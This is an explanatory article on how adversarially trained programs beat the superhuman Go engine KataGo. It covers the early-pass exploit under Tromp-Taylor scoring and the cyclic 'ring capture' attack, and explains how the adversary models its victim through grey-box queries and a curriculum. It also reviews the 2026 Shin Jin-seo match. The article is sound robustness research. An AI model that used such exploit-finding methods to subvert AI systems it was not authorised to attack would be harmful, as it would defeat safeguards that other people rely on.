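# How weak players beat superhuman Go programs

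## Go, KataGo and the evidence that it is superhuman

Go is a board game for two players, first played in China, in which each side tries to control more of the board than the other. KataGo is a free, open-source program that plays Go better than any human. David Wu, an American researcher in game AI, created it, and it learned mainly by playing against itself. From 2022 onwards, researchers trained programs that beat KataGo even though they lose to most amateur players. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes this result in detail. How surprising it is depends on how strong KataGo is in ordinary play, and the attacks rely on a few rules of the game.

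### The rules

The board is a grid of 19 by 19 lines. Black and White take turns placing a stone on an empty intersection, or point, and Black goes first. Stones never move, but players can capture them. A stone's liberties are the empty points next to it along the lines. Stones of the same colour that are next to each other along the lines form a group and share their liberties. When a player fills the last liberty of an enemy group, the whole group comes off the board.

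In this corner of a board, X is a black stone and O a white one:

```
5  . . . . .
4  . . X . .
3  . X O X .
2  . . . . .
1  . . . . .
   A B C D E
```

The white stone on C3 has four neighbouring points, and Black holds three of them. Its only liberty is C2. If it is Black's turn, Black can capture the stone by playing C2. If it is White's turn, White can play C2 instead, and the two connected white stones then have three liberties, at B2, D2 and C1. The same counting applies to a group of forty stones, which can all be captured in one move if their owner miscounts.

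A group is permanently safe once it has two eyes. An eye is an empty point, or a small empty space, that the group encloses. An enemy stone that fills an eye has no liberties. Most rules forbid that move, and others remove the stone immediately, unless it captures the surrounding group by filling its last liberty. An attacker can kill a group with one eye by filling all its outside liberties first and the eye last. This fails against two eyes because filling one leaves the other as a liberty. Players call a group alive if it has two eyes or can always make them, and dead if its owner cannot save it, even while its stones are still on the board. When two groups surround each other and neither has two eyes, the players usually race to fill the liberties of each other's group.

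In a ko, one player captures a single stone and the other could immediately recapture the stone that took it, returning the board to its earlier position. Every common rule set forbids the immediate recapture, since the captures could otherwise repeat forever. Positional superko is stricter and forbids any move that recreates an earlier position of the whole board. The difference can decide whether a large group lives. *Adversarial policies in Go*, a website of games from the attacks, includes one in which the attacking program captured two stones at move 345. The engine under attack needed to take one stone back, but superko barred the move, and the attacker completed its second eye at move 347.

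A player may also pass, and two passes in a row end the game. KataGo trained under the Tromp-Taylor rules, a short rule set for computer Go that uses area scoring. Each player gets one point for each of their stones and one for each empty point from which paths along empty points reach only their own stones. Human players normally agree which stones are dead and remove them before counting, but Tromp-Taylor has no such step. Suppose Black has walled off a corner of 20 points with one hopeless white stone inside it. Human players would give Black all 20 points. Under Tromp-Taylor, the 19 empty points connect to both colours and count for nobody, and White gets a point for the stone. To get all 20 points, Black has to capture the stone before the game ends. The extra moves don't lower Black's score under area scoring.

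Black moves first, which is an advantage, so White gets compensation points, called komi. The American Go teacher Nate Morse, whom Lantz interviewed in August 2026 in *go lives*, put fair komi at about 7.5 points. When the players differ in strength, the weaker one takes Black and starts with two or more handicap stones on the board, and White's komi drops to half a point or nothing. Morse estimated that two handicap stones are worth about 18 points.

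Go ranks are also based on handicaps. Amateurs start at around 30 kyu and rise to 1 kyu, then from 1 dan to about 7 dan. A difference of one rank corresponds to roughly one handicap stone. Professionals have a separate scale, from 1 to 9 dan, with much smaller gaps between ranks.

### How KataGo chooses a move

KataGo combines a neural network with a search. For a given position, the network's policy head gives each possible move a probability, which estimates how likely a careful search would be to choose it. The value head estimates the chance of winning. Wang and colleagues explain that the network's other outputs, such as a prediction of which player will own each point, are meant to speed up training and are not used to choose moves.

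The search method is Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible continuations one position at a time. Each pass begins at the current position and walks down the tree. In the standard form, the search takes at every step the move *a* with the largest value of

Q(a) + c · P(a) · √N / (1 + n(a))

Q(a) is the average of the value estimates the search has collected so far below move a, from the point of view of the player to move. P(a) is the policy head's probability for move a. N is the number of times the search has passed through the current position, n(a) is the number of times it then tried move a, and c is a constant that sets how widely it explores. When the search reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, the network evaluates it and the search updates the averages of all the moves that led there. One such pass is called a visit. Once the search has used up its visits,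 KataGo essentially plays the move with the most visits. With no search, it plays straight from the policy head.

An example shows how the two heads interact and how search can correct a bad first guess. Let c be 1, and suppose the search has made 100 visits, 80 to a natural-looking move with P = 0.6 and Q = 0.50 and 20 to an odd-looking move with P = 0.1 and Q = 0.58. The sums are about 0.57 and 0.63, so the next visit goes to the odd move. If its results hold up, it will eventually overtake the other move in visits.

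The search has limits, though. At this stage, even an untried move has an exploration bonus of only 0.01 if the policy head gives it a probability of 0.001, so the search may not visit it for a long time. Q is an average of the value head's estimates, so if the value head misjudges a whole class of positions, extra visits mostly repeat the mistake until the search is deep enough to reach positions that the network judges correctly.

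### Learning by self-play

KataGo's training follows the pattern of AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go, chess and shogi. The current network plays games against itself, using search on both sides. Training then adjusts the policy head to predict the moves that the search favoured, and the value head to predict the winner of each game. The improved network plays the next batch of games, and the cycle repeats.

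Each round should produce a better player because a search that looks ahead usually finds better moves than the policy head does alone. Once the policy head has learned to imitate the search, it can give, without searching, roughly the answer that used to take hundreds of visits. The next search starts from this improved policy and finds even better moves.

Self-play can train weaknesses out of KataGo, but it isn't guaranteed to remove them all. If one copy of the network has a bad habit that the other copy exploits, the losses train the habit away. Wang and colleagues point out that idealised versions of self-play provably converge to a Nash equilibrium, which in a game like Go means a way of playing that no opponent can exploit. That proof doesn't cover KataGo's actual training. Go has around 10^172 possible positions, and the network learns most about the kinds that come up in its own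 games. If a kind of position never comes up in those games, a mistake in it can go uncorrected for a very long time.

### Evidence from other programs and from professionals

Much of the case for KataGo's strength is indirect. ELF OpenGo, an earlier program from Facebook's AI researchers, played 20 games against four professionals from the world's top 30 and won all of them. KataGo then beat ELF OpenGo and Leela Zero, another strong open-source engine, after 513 GPU-days of training. A GPU-day is one Nvidia V100 chip running for a day. By the time of the attacks, KataGo's networks had been trained for more than 15,000 GPU-days.

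Twenty wins in twenty games is impressive but not overwhelming statistical evidence. If the games are treated as independent, the result is still compatible, at the usual 95 per cent level, with professionals winning up to about 14 per cent of the time. Inferring that KataGo beats professionals because it beats ELF also assumes that strength carries over from one opponent to the next. That assumption is reasonable for opponents who all try to play good Go, and the later KataGo networks had roughly thirty times the training of the version that beat ELF, so there is plenty of margin.

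Wang and colleagues also estimated the strength of the 2022 network, which they attacked, at different amounts of search. They judge it much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits a move, and stronger still at 10 million. Their estimates without search are less consistent. In one place they call KataGo's bare policy network competitive with top professionals, and in another they compare the 2022 network without search to a top-100 European player, who would be considerably weaker, since nearly all the leading professionals are East Asian. The lower estimate is safer to use. It puts KataGo without search at the level of a very strong human player, so beating it is a smaller achievement than beating it at 4,096 visits, where no human can match it in normal play.

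Professionals no longer ask for even games against Go programs. Morse describes popular online games in which professionals receive two handicap stones against FineArt, a Chinese engine, at one minute a move. He puts FineArt's win rate at about 90 per cent, and a little lower against the best players. These are a commentator's round figures for a program other than KataGo, but they give a sense of the gap between programs and professionals.

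Morse goes further and thinks KataGo is within one stone, about 14 points, of perfect play. His main reason is that games between top engines are extremely close. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because two copies of the same network share the same blind spots. Their games would be just as close if both were badly wrong about some kind of position that neither brings about. Morse partly allows for this, since the perfect player he imagines doesn't know where KataGo goes wrong.

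### The 2026 match against Shin Jin-seo

In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, a Korean 9-dan professional and the world's top-ranked player, played three games against KataGo in Seoul. He won the match 2–1 with a two-stone handicap in every game.

The Hankyung media group staged the match to mark ten years since AlphaGo, DeepMind's first Go program, beat Lee Sedol. Lee lost 4–1 in 2016 and the Chinese champion Ke Jie lost 3–0 in 2017, both in even games. *2점 깔고 도전합니다”... 신진서 9단이 ‘3억+제네시스’ 걸고 AI 카타고와 벌이는 세기의 대결* (이, 2026) reports that Shin told the organisers it was impossible to beat today's AI in an even game; Shin expected to be the favourite with three handicap stones and thought two were worth a try. Shin had five hours for each game, then a single overtime period of 30 seconds. KataGo had no overall limit but had to play each move within 20 seconds.

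KataGo ran on modest hardware, four Nvidia RTX 3090 graphics cards, and could not compute during Shin's turns, according to *第三次围棋“人机大战”开打* (2026) in the Guangzhou newspaper 羊城晚报. Under the rules, a player could resign only when at least 30 points behind or after losing a large group. In practice games at home, Shin had never beaten the AI with a two-stone handicap.

| Game | Date | Handicap | Moves | Result |
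|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 July | Two stones | 245 | KataGo won by resignation |
| 2 | 19 July | Two stones | 290 or 299 | Shin won by 4.5 points |
| 3 | 21 July | Two stones | 221 | Shin won by 11.5 points |

KataGo began the first game with a strange third move, which Shin said afterwards had made all the preparation useless. Shin played cautiously and the lead shrank. After a mistake at move 90, Shin had to attack a white group in the centre but could not kill it, and resigned after 245 moves (이, 2026, *이세돌 이후 10년… 신진서도 넘지 못한 AI의 벽*).

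For the second game Shin changed plan. The idea, according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), was to open with a huge standard sequence that fills a corner and leaves KataGo less room to catch up. Morse adds that Shin knew the sequence by heart from studying KataGo's own answers, whereas KataGo's play makes no allowance for an opponent who has memorised anything. A hard fight followed in the middle of the game, and Shin survived it. The win made Shin the first professional to beat KataGo in an official game, as 천 (2026), in *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승*, reported. (The two newspapers disagree about the number of moves, 290 in the Korean one and 299 in the Chinese.)

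The third game was calmer. Shin avoided fights, built a large framework from the top of the board into the centre and turned it into territory. The two handicap stones gave Black an 18.5-point lead and a 99 per cent chance of winning at the start, according to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026). That percentage assumes two players of equal strength, and Shin had lost from the same kind of start four days earlier.

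Some headlines left out the handicap. 강 (2026), in *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*, announced a comeback win over KataGo and identified it as a two-stone match only in the photo caption. The headline of PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* also omits the handicap and refers to a "3-hour match", although the second game alone took nearly five hours. PC Gamer wrote in its opening sentence that Shin became the first human to defeat KataGo on 21 July. But Shin's first win came on 19 July, and other people had beaten KataGo years earlier by copying the trick that the attacking programs found.

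After accounting for the handicap, the scores support the view that KataGo is the stronger player. Shin started about 18 points ahead and won the second game by 4.5 points and the third by 11.5, so KataGo made up roughly 14 points in the second game and 7 in the third. Without the head start, Shin would probably have lost both. These estimates are rough because a player with a lead gives up points on purpose to keep the game simple, and Morse thinks Shin did that.

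The match suggests the gap is smaller than many people had assumed. If KataGo really won 90 per cent of two-stone games against a player like Shin, it would lose at least two games out of three only about 3 per cent of the time. But Shin had far more time to think than professionals get in the online games, and he was playing for real prize money. KataGo was also not set to its full strength for handicap games. Morse says the organisers had turned down some of the settings that make it play more aggressively against a weaker opponent, and they may turn them up next year. Three games are too few to show which of these explanations is right, but Shin would not be the favourite in an even game under any of them.

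Shin did not win by the cyclic attack, which captures a ring of stones that KataGo wrongly treats as safe. When Lantz asked about this, Morse said it was "not at all part of how Shin Jinseo won". The conditions the newspapers published did not forbid it. Morse thinks Shin could have tried it but that it would have been "lame", since anyone can do it and people wanted to see a real game. Morse also believes it would no longer have worked, because KataGo has since trained on such positions, but nobody tested this in Seoul.

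## The pass attack: training a program to beat one opponent

In November 2022 Wang and colleagues posted the first version of their paper, then titled *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs*. It described a small program that won nearly every game against KataGo's network when KataGo played without search, but lost badly to a beginner. The program was an adversary, meaning it was trained only to beat one opponent, called the victim, which stayed fixed throughout the training. The approach grew out of earlier experiments with robots and board games.

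### Earlier attacks

Adam Gleave, one of the paper's two lead authors, had first tried the idea on simulated robots in *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019), which attacked victims that other researchers had trained by self-play. In one game, a humanoid runner has to cross a finish line and a humanoid blocker has to stop it. A normal blocker won 47 per cent of the time. The adversarial blocker won 86 per cent of the time and never stood up. It lay contorted on the ground, and the runner fell over without being touched. The adversary had trained for less than 3 per cent as many time steps as its victim.

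Gleave and colleagues then hid the blocker's position from the runner. The blinded runner did worse against a normal blocker, losing 78 per cent of its games, but it won 99 per cent against the adversary. The adversary had therefore been winning through what the runner saw, not by getting in its way. Strange behaviour alone doesn't explain its wins, since blockers that moved at random or did nothing won less than 1 per cent of games. Retraining the runner against the adversary cut the adversary's win rate from 87 per cent to about 10 per cent. But a new adversary, trained against the retrained runner, won at least as often as the first one had, this time by tripping the runner up.

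These robots were clumsy by human standards, so the result might only have meant that weak players are easy to fool. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, took a similar idea to chess and Go. They wanted to estimate a player's exploitability, which for a fixed player π is

exploitability(π) = v* − v(π, b(π))

Here v* is the value of the game under perfect play, b(π) is the best possible opponent for π, and v(π, b(π)) is what π scores against that opponent. Nobody can compute the best opponent in a game as large as Go. But if π is fixed, its opponent can treat it as part of the environment, so finding a good opponent becomes an ordinary learning problem. A program can learn to play well against π by trial and error, and its results give a lower bound on π's exploitability.

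Their Go victim was a replica of AlphaZero. According to Wang and colleagues, the adversary in a later version of the study won 90 per cent of games when the replica played without search and 65 per cent when it used 800 visits a move. The replica's strength is hard to determine because it never played KataGo or a human. Wang and colleagues compared it indirectly with three opponents of known strength, and their estimates ranged from the world's top 300 to slightly superhuman. In chess, the 2020 version of the method beat a network from early in training but failed against later ones.

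In the 2020 version of the Go exploit, the adversary did not pass until the board was almost full. Both players then passed and the adversary won on the count, although the victim, AlphaZero, had predicted a win for itself until the end. The victim's policy head gave passing such a low probability that the search rarely explored it earlier, and its value head rated the position after a pass as a certain win. In one case a longer search lowered that estimate to 0.23, but by then passing had so many visits that the victim passed anyway. Timbers and colleagues pointed out that human players would have removed the dead stones and given AlphaZero the win.

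In *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) attacked single positions instead of whole games. They took positions from recorded games and added one or two meaningless stones, usually deep inside territory that one player already controlled. They used a strong engine running 800 simulations to check that each stone changed the chance of winning no more than a pass would. With two added stones, they could make KataGo, running at 50 visits, play a losing move in 58 per cent of the games they tried. The attack worked more than 90 per cent of the time against networks playing without search. In one position, KataGo, playing Black, could have killed a valuable white group but saved four of its own stones instead. Amateur players who reviewed the examples found the move obviously bad in 90 per cent of them.

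Nobody could carry out this attack in a real game, because an attacker can't place the victim's stones and has to use a turn to place each of their own. Lan and colleagues showed that KataGo can blunder in positions very close to ordinary ones, but not that an opponent could steer a game towards such a position.

### How the adversary learns

Wang and colleagues wanted an adversary that starts from an empty board, plays only legal moves and wins the game. They gave it what they call grey-box access to the victim, which means it can run any position through the victim's network and use the output, any number of times, but can't read the network's weights. The researchers chose this restriction, since KataGo's weights are public. Anyone who can run their own copy of a commercial program has the same kind of access. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, an explainer from early 2023, compares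 it to reading KataGo's mind.

The researchers also had to rule out that they had simply trained a better Go engine, which would beat KataGo without exposing any particular flaw. So they tracked how much compute the training used, and they looked for a third player who loses to KataGo but beats the adversary.

The adversary trains with a modified version of KataGo's own training loop. It plays against the victim, a frozen copy of KataGo, instead of itself, and learns only from positions where it is the one to move. If it also learned from the victim's turns, it would learn to imitate KataGo.

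The search also changes. In self-play, a program can use its own network to predict its opponent's replies, because the opponent is a copy of itself. Against KataGo those predictions would be wrong. The adversary's search therefore uses two networks. On its own turns it picks moves by the usual formula, using its own network. On the victim's turns it queries the victim's policy head and draws a reply at random from the probabilities it gets back. Over many visits, the estimated value of a move *a* approaches

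V(a) = Σ P_victim(b) · V(a, b)

where the sum runs over the victim's possible replies *b*, and V(a, b) is the adversary's estimate of its chances after both moves. Wang and colleagues call this method A-MCTS-S, for adversarial Monte Carlo tree search with sampling.

Suppose the adversary is considering placing a stone inside the victim's territory, where the victim can capture it. The victim wins if it captures the stone and loses if it passes, and its policy head gives 0.97 to passing and 0.03 to capturing. An ordinary search models the opponent as choosing the best reply, which is to capture, so it values the adversary's move at close to 0. A-MCTS-S uses the victim's own probabilities and values the move at 0.97, so it can be the adversary's best move even though it would be worthless against a competent player.

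A-MCTS-S models the victim perfectly if the victim plays straight from its policy head. A victim that searches often finds better replies than its policy head alone, so A-MCTS-S underestimates it. The exact version, A-MCTS-R (for recursive), runs the victim's full search at each of the victim's turns in the adversary's search. This multiplies the work by the victim's number of visits. An adversary that uses 600 visits and simulates 100 of the victim's visits at each one needs about 60,000 extra visits for a single move. Wang and colleagues trained with A-MCTS-S and used A-MCTS-R mainly to find out how much a better model of the victim would help.

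The third change is that the adversary starts as a small network with random weights. One evaluation takes about a fiftieth of the computation that the 2022 network needs. Copying KataGo's weights would have broken the access rule, and a random start favors finding weaknesses over refining normal play. But a random player loses every game against KataGo, and identical results are hard to learn from. KataGo's extra training targets, such as which player will own each point, help because even a lost game contains information about them.

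Wang and colleagues also trained the adversary on a curriculum of increasingly strong victims. The adversary first plays an older, weaker KataGo network and moves on to the next once it wins more than half its games. The first run had six victims, ending with the 2022 network, and none of them used search. Timbers and colleagues had already combined AlphaZero-style training with a search that uses the opponent's policy, and Wang and colleagues don't present their method as a conceptual breakthrough. The result is striking partly because the attack is so simple.

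### Taking a corner and waiting for a pass

The best adversary won 1,047 of 1,048 games (99.9 per cent) against KataGo's 2022 network when the network played without search. If the players alternate colours, perfect play averages half a win per game. KataGo averaged about a thousandth of a win, so its exploitability in this setting is close to the maximum of one half.

That figure doesn't measure how hard the weakness was to find. Timbers and colleagues note that a strong chess player with one fatal weakness is as exploitable as a player who always resigns, and suggest looking at how much training the exploit takes. Training this adversary took 20.4 GPU-days and about 92,000 games. KataGo's training had taken at least 15,881 GPU-days and about 57 million games, so the adversary needed 0.13 per cent of the computation.

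The adversary walls off one corner, lets KataGo surround the rest of the board, and places a few weak stones in KataGo's area. KataGo could easily capture most of them, but it passes instead. The adversary then ends the game by passing too. Under Tromp-Taylor rules, KataGo doesn't score most of its area because the weak stones are still there, while the adversary scores its whole corner.

Wang and colleagues examined 250 of these games. KataGo passed and lost in 247 of them, and kept playing and won in the other three. After KataGo played its last stone, its network always estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5 per cent and predicted a win by 134.5 points on average, but it was one move away from losing by an average of 86 points.

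This invented position shows how the same board can produce both numbers. Suppose the adversary is White, with 6.5 points of komi. It owns a corner of 110 points and has 20 hopeless stones elsewhere. KataGo has 50 stones, and the remaining 181 points are empty and connect to both colours.

| Method of counting | Adversary (White) | KataGo (Black) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players remove dead stones first | 110 + 6.5 = 116.5 | 50 + 181 + 20 = 251 | KataGo wins by 134.5 |
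| Tromp-Taylor, with the stones left on | 110 + 20 + 6.5 = 136.5 | 50 | Adversary wins by 86.5 |

The adversary's own network predicted the result from these positions with a typical error of about 2 points, compared with more than 220 for KataGo's network. So even a network much smaller than KataGo's can learn to judge such endings. Wang and colleagues suspect that KataGo misjudged them because the games were so unlike those it had played against itself.

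The adversary's skill was also very narrow. One of the researchers, a novice weaker than 20 kyu, played it twice and won both games overwhelmingly. The test slightly favoured the human, because the adversary's search was still predicting KataGo's replies rather than a person's. But the strategy is unlikely to work against a person who knows not to pass early. As the adversary specialised in beating the 2022 network, it also became worse at beating other versions of KataGo. Its win rate against the first network in its curriculum fell from more than 90 per cent to about 22 per cent.

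A little search was enough to stop the pass attack. When the 2022 network used 8 visits a move, the adversary's win rate with A-MCTS-S fell to 15.3 per cent, and giving the adversary more visits didn't help. With A-MCTS-R it still won 87.8 per cent of games against 8 visits, but only 8 per cent against 16. By 32 visits the attack no longer worked with either method. This is probably because the search only has to look two moves ahead. When it tries a pass followed by the adversary's pass, the game ends, so it uses the real score instead of the value head's estimate.

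The first version of the paper reported that the attack worked against more search, including a 54 per cent win rate against KataGo at 64 visits when the adversary used 4,096. Its claim to beat a near-superhuman player rested on results like that one. The figures in the 2023 version are much lower. Wang and colleagues rate the 2022 network as a weak professional without search, within the world's top 500 at 8 visits, and superhuman only beyond about 128. On these ratings, the pass attack beats KataGo at a professional level but doesn't come close to beating it at a superhuman one.

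### The dispute over scoring

Lan and colleagues objected that the adversary "still loses to KataGo" under a realistic count, which removes dead stones from the board. Timbers and colleagues had attached the same caveat to their own Go result. The 2023 explainer groups the passing trick with the "uninteresting exploits" that work only on versions of KataGo with little or no search.

Some of Wang and colleagues' own tests support the objection. They wrote a program that plays random legal moves around the edge of the board, and it won 45 per cent of its games as White against the 2022 network without search. The first network in the curriculum lost every game to a program that played random moves anywhere. These crude methods usually win because of komi and almost never win as Black. The trained adversary plays better than they do, winning with either colour and often by more than 50 points,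 but it exploits the same tendency of the network to stop too soon.

Wang and colleagues reply that KataGo lost under rules it had trained on. They used a version of Tromp-Taylor that was at least as common in KataGo's training as any other rule set, and the network receives the rules as part of its input. This version automatically removes some dead stones, if they lie in territory so secure that its owner could pass for the rest of the game and still keep it. But it leaves the adversary's other dead stones on the board for the count, and nothing in the rules KataGo received indicated otherwise.

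KataGo has an option called friendlyPassOk, which makes it more likely to pass the way people do, but Wang and colleagues left it off. With the option on, the same novice copied the adversary's strategy by hand and won by 18.5 points against a KataGo bot ranked 8 dan on the KGS server, but the novice couldn't make the strategy work against KataGo as set up in the main experiments.

The reply shows that KataGo made a real mistake. Its training rewarded winning under the stated rules, and its network's estimate of the result under those rules was off by more than 200 points. But the mistake was about when to stop playing. KataGo was right about who controlled the board and only needed to keep playing and capture a few stones. The objection therefore still holds for skill at Go. To show that KataGo misunderstands the fighting itself, an attack would have to work when passing early is impossible.

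### Taking away the early pass

Wang and colleagues ran that test by changing KataGo's code so that, after each search, it discards the option of passing as long as it has a legal move outside its own secure territory. The code defines security strictly, using "pass-alive" groups, which the opponent could never capture even if their owner passed on every turn. David Benson's 1976 algorithm finds these groups quickly. In practice, KataGo now had to keep playing until it had dealt with the adversary's weak stones. The adversary lost all 1,600 games against the modified program, which confirms that it had been winning because KataGo passed early.

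The fix makes KataGo play on long after a game is decided, which is tedious for human opponents, and it relies on hand-coded Go knowledge. It also creates a new weakness in positions called seki, where two opposing groups share their last liberties and whoever plays there first gets captured, so neither player should move there. A player who isn't allowed to pass may have to. In one example, the unmodified KataGo passed and won by 8.5 points, while the modified version had to fill one of the shared liberties, lost its stones in the corner and would have lost the game by 25.5. Wang and colleagues discovered this weakness after they started an adversary from the weights of an early KataGo network instead of random ones. The adversary learned to set up sekis, and it beat the modified KataGo but lost to the original.

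They then barred the early pass and ran the whole method again with a much longer curriculum of 28 stages. The curriculum began with a far weaker KataGo network and reached the 2022 network, still without search, at the eleventh stage. In the remaining stages the victim's search grew from 2 visits a move to 131,072, and the adversary had to win 75 per cent of its games before each increase. The resulting adversary beat KataGo by capturing a large ring of its stones, so KataGo lost under any way of counting.

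## The cyclic attack: capturing a ring of stones

The new adversary wins by getting KataGo to form a ring of stones and then capturing it. The adversary places a small group of stones, and KataGo surrounds them with stones that join into a closed loop, or cyclic group. The adversary then surrounds the loop from the outside and captures it by filling its liberties. Wang and colleagues learned of this weakness only after they had trained the adversary.

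This invented position shows the end of such an attack in the middle of a larger board. X is KataGo, playing Black, and O is the adversary, whose outer stones are safe. The letters and numbers only label the diagram.

```
6  . O O O O O .
5  O X X X X X O
4  O X O O O X O
3  O X O . O X O
2  O X X X X X O
1  . O O O O O .
   A B C D E F G
```

KataGo, playing Black, has a ring of 14 stones. White has filled every point next to the ring except D3, which is inside it, so D3 is the ring's only liberty. D3 is also the only liberty of the five white stones inside. If it is White's turn, White plays D3 and captures the ring. If it is Black's turn, Black plays D3, captures the five white stones and has enough room inside to make two eyes.

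Large captures decide games because the points go from one player to the other. If a ring and the area inside it cover 60 points, capturing the ring moves the score by about 120. The adversary can therefore give KataGo most of the board early and still win.

### One game, move by move

Kellin Pelrine, a 6-dan-level player on the research team, analysed one typical game. KataGo played Black, using the 2022 network and 1,600 visits a move, and was barred from passing early. The adversary was a late but not final version using 600 visits a move, according to *Adversarial policies in Go*.

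The adversary played poor, unconventional moves from the start. By move 9, KataGo's estimated chance of winning was above 90 per cent. The estimate was reasonable, since a strong human would also have had a large advantage from that position.

At move 20 the adversary started building a small square group of four stones in one quarter of the board, which was dead by normal judgement. Elsewhere the adversary played mostly on the second and third lines from the edge, leaving the centre to KataGo. Wang and colleagues suspect that this helps the adversary later, because KataGo is so strong in the centre that it ignores many of the adversary's moves there.

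At move 74 the adversary began to use its "dead" stones to surround KataGo's stones in the top left. This took more than 100 moves, during which KataGo's stones formed a ring. As late as move 189, KataGo could have saved the ring with a simple move and won by a huge margin, but it played elsewhere. (One sentence in the paper attributes move 189 to the adversary, but KataGo was Black, who plays the odd-numbered moves, and the diagram's caption attributes the mistake to KataGo.) The adversary won by 83.5 points after another 109 moves.

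Pelrine thinks that even someone who had played Go for a few months or less might have found a saving move. The player would only have to notice that enemy stones were closing in on a large group and check how many liberties it had left, which takes no deep reading. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) describes an even simpler defence against later versions of the attack, which is to capture the stones inside the ring first. Those stones have few liberties and cannot be defended, and the paper estimates that an amateur would get this right virtually every time. These are experts' judgements and not the results of a trial with beginners, but they are consistent with weak human players beating the adversary.

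### KataGo's estimates as it loses

In a typical loss, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at above 99 per cent for most of the game. The estimate then collapses, often only one move before the adversary captures the ring.

Wang and colleagues measured this error over many games at 4,096 visits using cross-entropy, −ln(p), where p is the probability KataGo gave the eventual winner. A probability of 50 per cent gives an error of 0.69, and 1 per cent gives 4.6. In the games that the adversary won, KataGo's average error was higher than in self-play for most of the game. It fell to nearly the self-play level only about 40 to 50 moves from the end.

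Sometimes the estimate swings back and forth first. KataGo made the estimates below near the end of one game, which it played as White at 4,096 visits and without the pass restriction.

| Move | KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning |
|---|---|
| 248 | 91% |
| 250 | below 1% |
| 254 | above 99% |
| 266 | below 1% |
| 268 | 99% |
| 272 | below 1% |

The adversary captured the ring at move 273 and won by 140.5 points. The swings in KataGo's estimated chance of winning came during a ko fight, in which each player makes threats elsewhere to win the right to recapture. A ko fight can change who is winning, so not every swing was necessarily a mistake. But five moves before it lost the ring, KataGo put its chance of winning at 99 per cent. The adversary's estimates changed much more slowly and were less confident.

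The search probably fails to correct the error because the value head rates the ring as safe, so lines of play in which KataGo ignores the threat look like easy wins. (Why the value head misjudges rings in the first place is a separate question.)

### Results up to 4,096 visits

The final adversary, using 600 visits a move, won nearly every game against the 2022 network, even at the superhuman level of 4,096 visits.

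| KataGo's search | Early pass | Games | Adversary's wins | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Barred | 1,048 | 1,048 | 100% |
| None | Allowed | 1,000 | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 visits | Barred | 1,052 | 1,007 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 visits | Allowed | 1,000 | 973 | 97.3% |

The samples are large enough that, even in the first row, the upper end of the 95 per cent confidence interval for KataGo's chance of winning a game is about 0.35 per cent.

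The games with the early pass allowed tested whether the attack depended on the change to KataGo. The adversary had trained only against the modified version, and barring the pass had created a new weakness in seki positions. If the adversary had relied on that weakness or another side effect of the change, it should have done worse against the original program, but it did slightly better. The modified version was also only a little weaker than the original, winning 456 of 1,000 games against it without search and 461 of 1,000 when both used 2,048 visits.

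The games are rarely close. *Adversarial policies in Go* shows ten sample games at 4,096 visits with the early pass barred. The adversary won seven by more than 100 points and one by 47.5, and lost the other two by 155.5 and 231.5. Wang and colleagues explain that a successful attack takes a huge group off the board, while a failed one leaves the adversary with next to nothing.

They also studied ten games that the adversary lost at 1,600 visits. In every one, it had built a ring or was one stone short of completing it. In four of them, it could have captured the ring at once or on its next turn, but it played elsewhere and let KataGo save the stones. One cause was that the adversary's search predicts KataGo's replies from the policy head alone, so it sometimes predicted that KataGo would keep playing elsewhere when KataGo's full search was about to find the defence. In the other six games,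 KataGo broke through the encirclement by capturing some of the surrounding stones or connecting the ring to another group. KataGo may still not have detected the threat, because most of these moves would also make sense when finishing off a won game.

The attack needs space on the board. The adversary trained on every board size from 7×7 to 19×19, but in tests against KataGo at 8,192 visits, it built rings and won only on boards of 12×12 and larger. Even the tiny ring in the diagram above, with its outer stones, takes up a block of seven points by six, and the adversary also needs enough of the rest of the board to win. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024), an independent study from Taiwan, also describes the rings as usually covering a wide area of the board.

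### Simple scripts do not work

KataGo might have lost simply because the adversary's moves were so strange. To test this, Wang and colleagues wrote four programs that play by fixed rules:

- Edge plays random legal moves as close to the edge of the board as it can.
- Spiral plays along the edge too, but in a fixed anticlockwise order, so that its stones form a spiral.
- Random plays any legal move.
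- Mirror copies KataGo's last move, reflected across a diagonal of the board.

Each script also passed if KataGo had passed and the script would win if the game ended. Edge had won 45 per cent of its games as White against the original KataGo without search. When KataGo could not pass early, none of the scripts worked, even when it used no search, although Mirror won very occasionally. For the original KataGo, 4 visits a move were enough to stop all four scripts from working well.

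Strange moves alone are therefore not enough to beat KataGo when it has to play the game out. But none of the scripts is written to build a ring, so the test doesn't measure how much skill the cyclic attack takes beyond knowing the trick.

### What the training cost

The final cyclic adversary took 2,223 GPU-days to train, about 109 times as much as the pass adversary. The 2023 paper says this was 14 per cent of the compute used to train KataGo's 2022 network, which it estimates at 15,881 GPU-days. Tseng and colleagues use the same figure for the adversary but estimate 21,681 GPU-days for KataGo, which lowers the proportion to 10 per cent.

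The amount of computation used to train KataGo is uncertain because volunteers ran the later part of the training on their own computers. The earlier part, which has better records, took 6,730 GPU-days and produced about 1,229 million of the 2,899 million training positions that the 2022 network learned from. Wang and colleagues assumed that each of the volunteers' positions took at least as much computation as an earlier one. They scaled up the 6,730 GPU-days in proportion to get a lower bound of about 15,900 GPU-days.

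Tseng and colleagues made two corrections. The documented run had begun with small, cheap networks, so they took the cost per position from its last 118.5 days, when the networks were larger. That came to about 7.165 GPU-days per million positions. They then added 25 per cent because the volunteers' games used more search. For the remaining 1,669 million or so positions, the total is

6,730 + 1,669 × 7.165 × 1.25 ≈ 21,680 GPU-days

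The 10 per cent figure is therefore the better estimate, though still a rough one.

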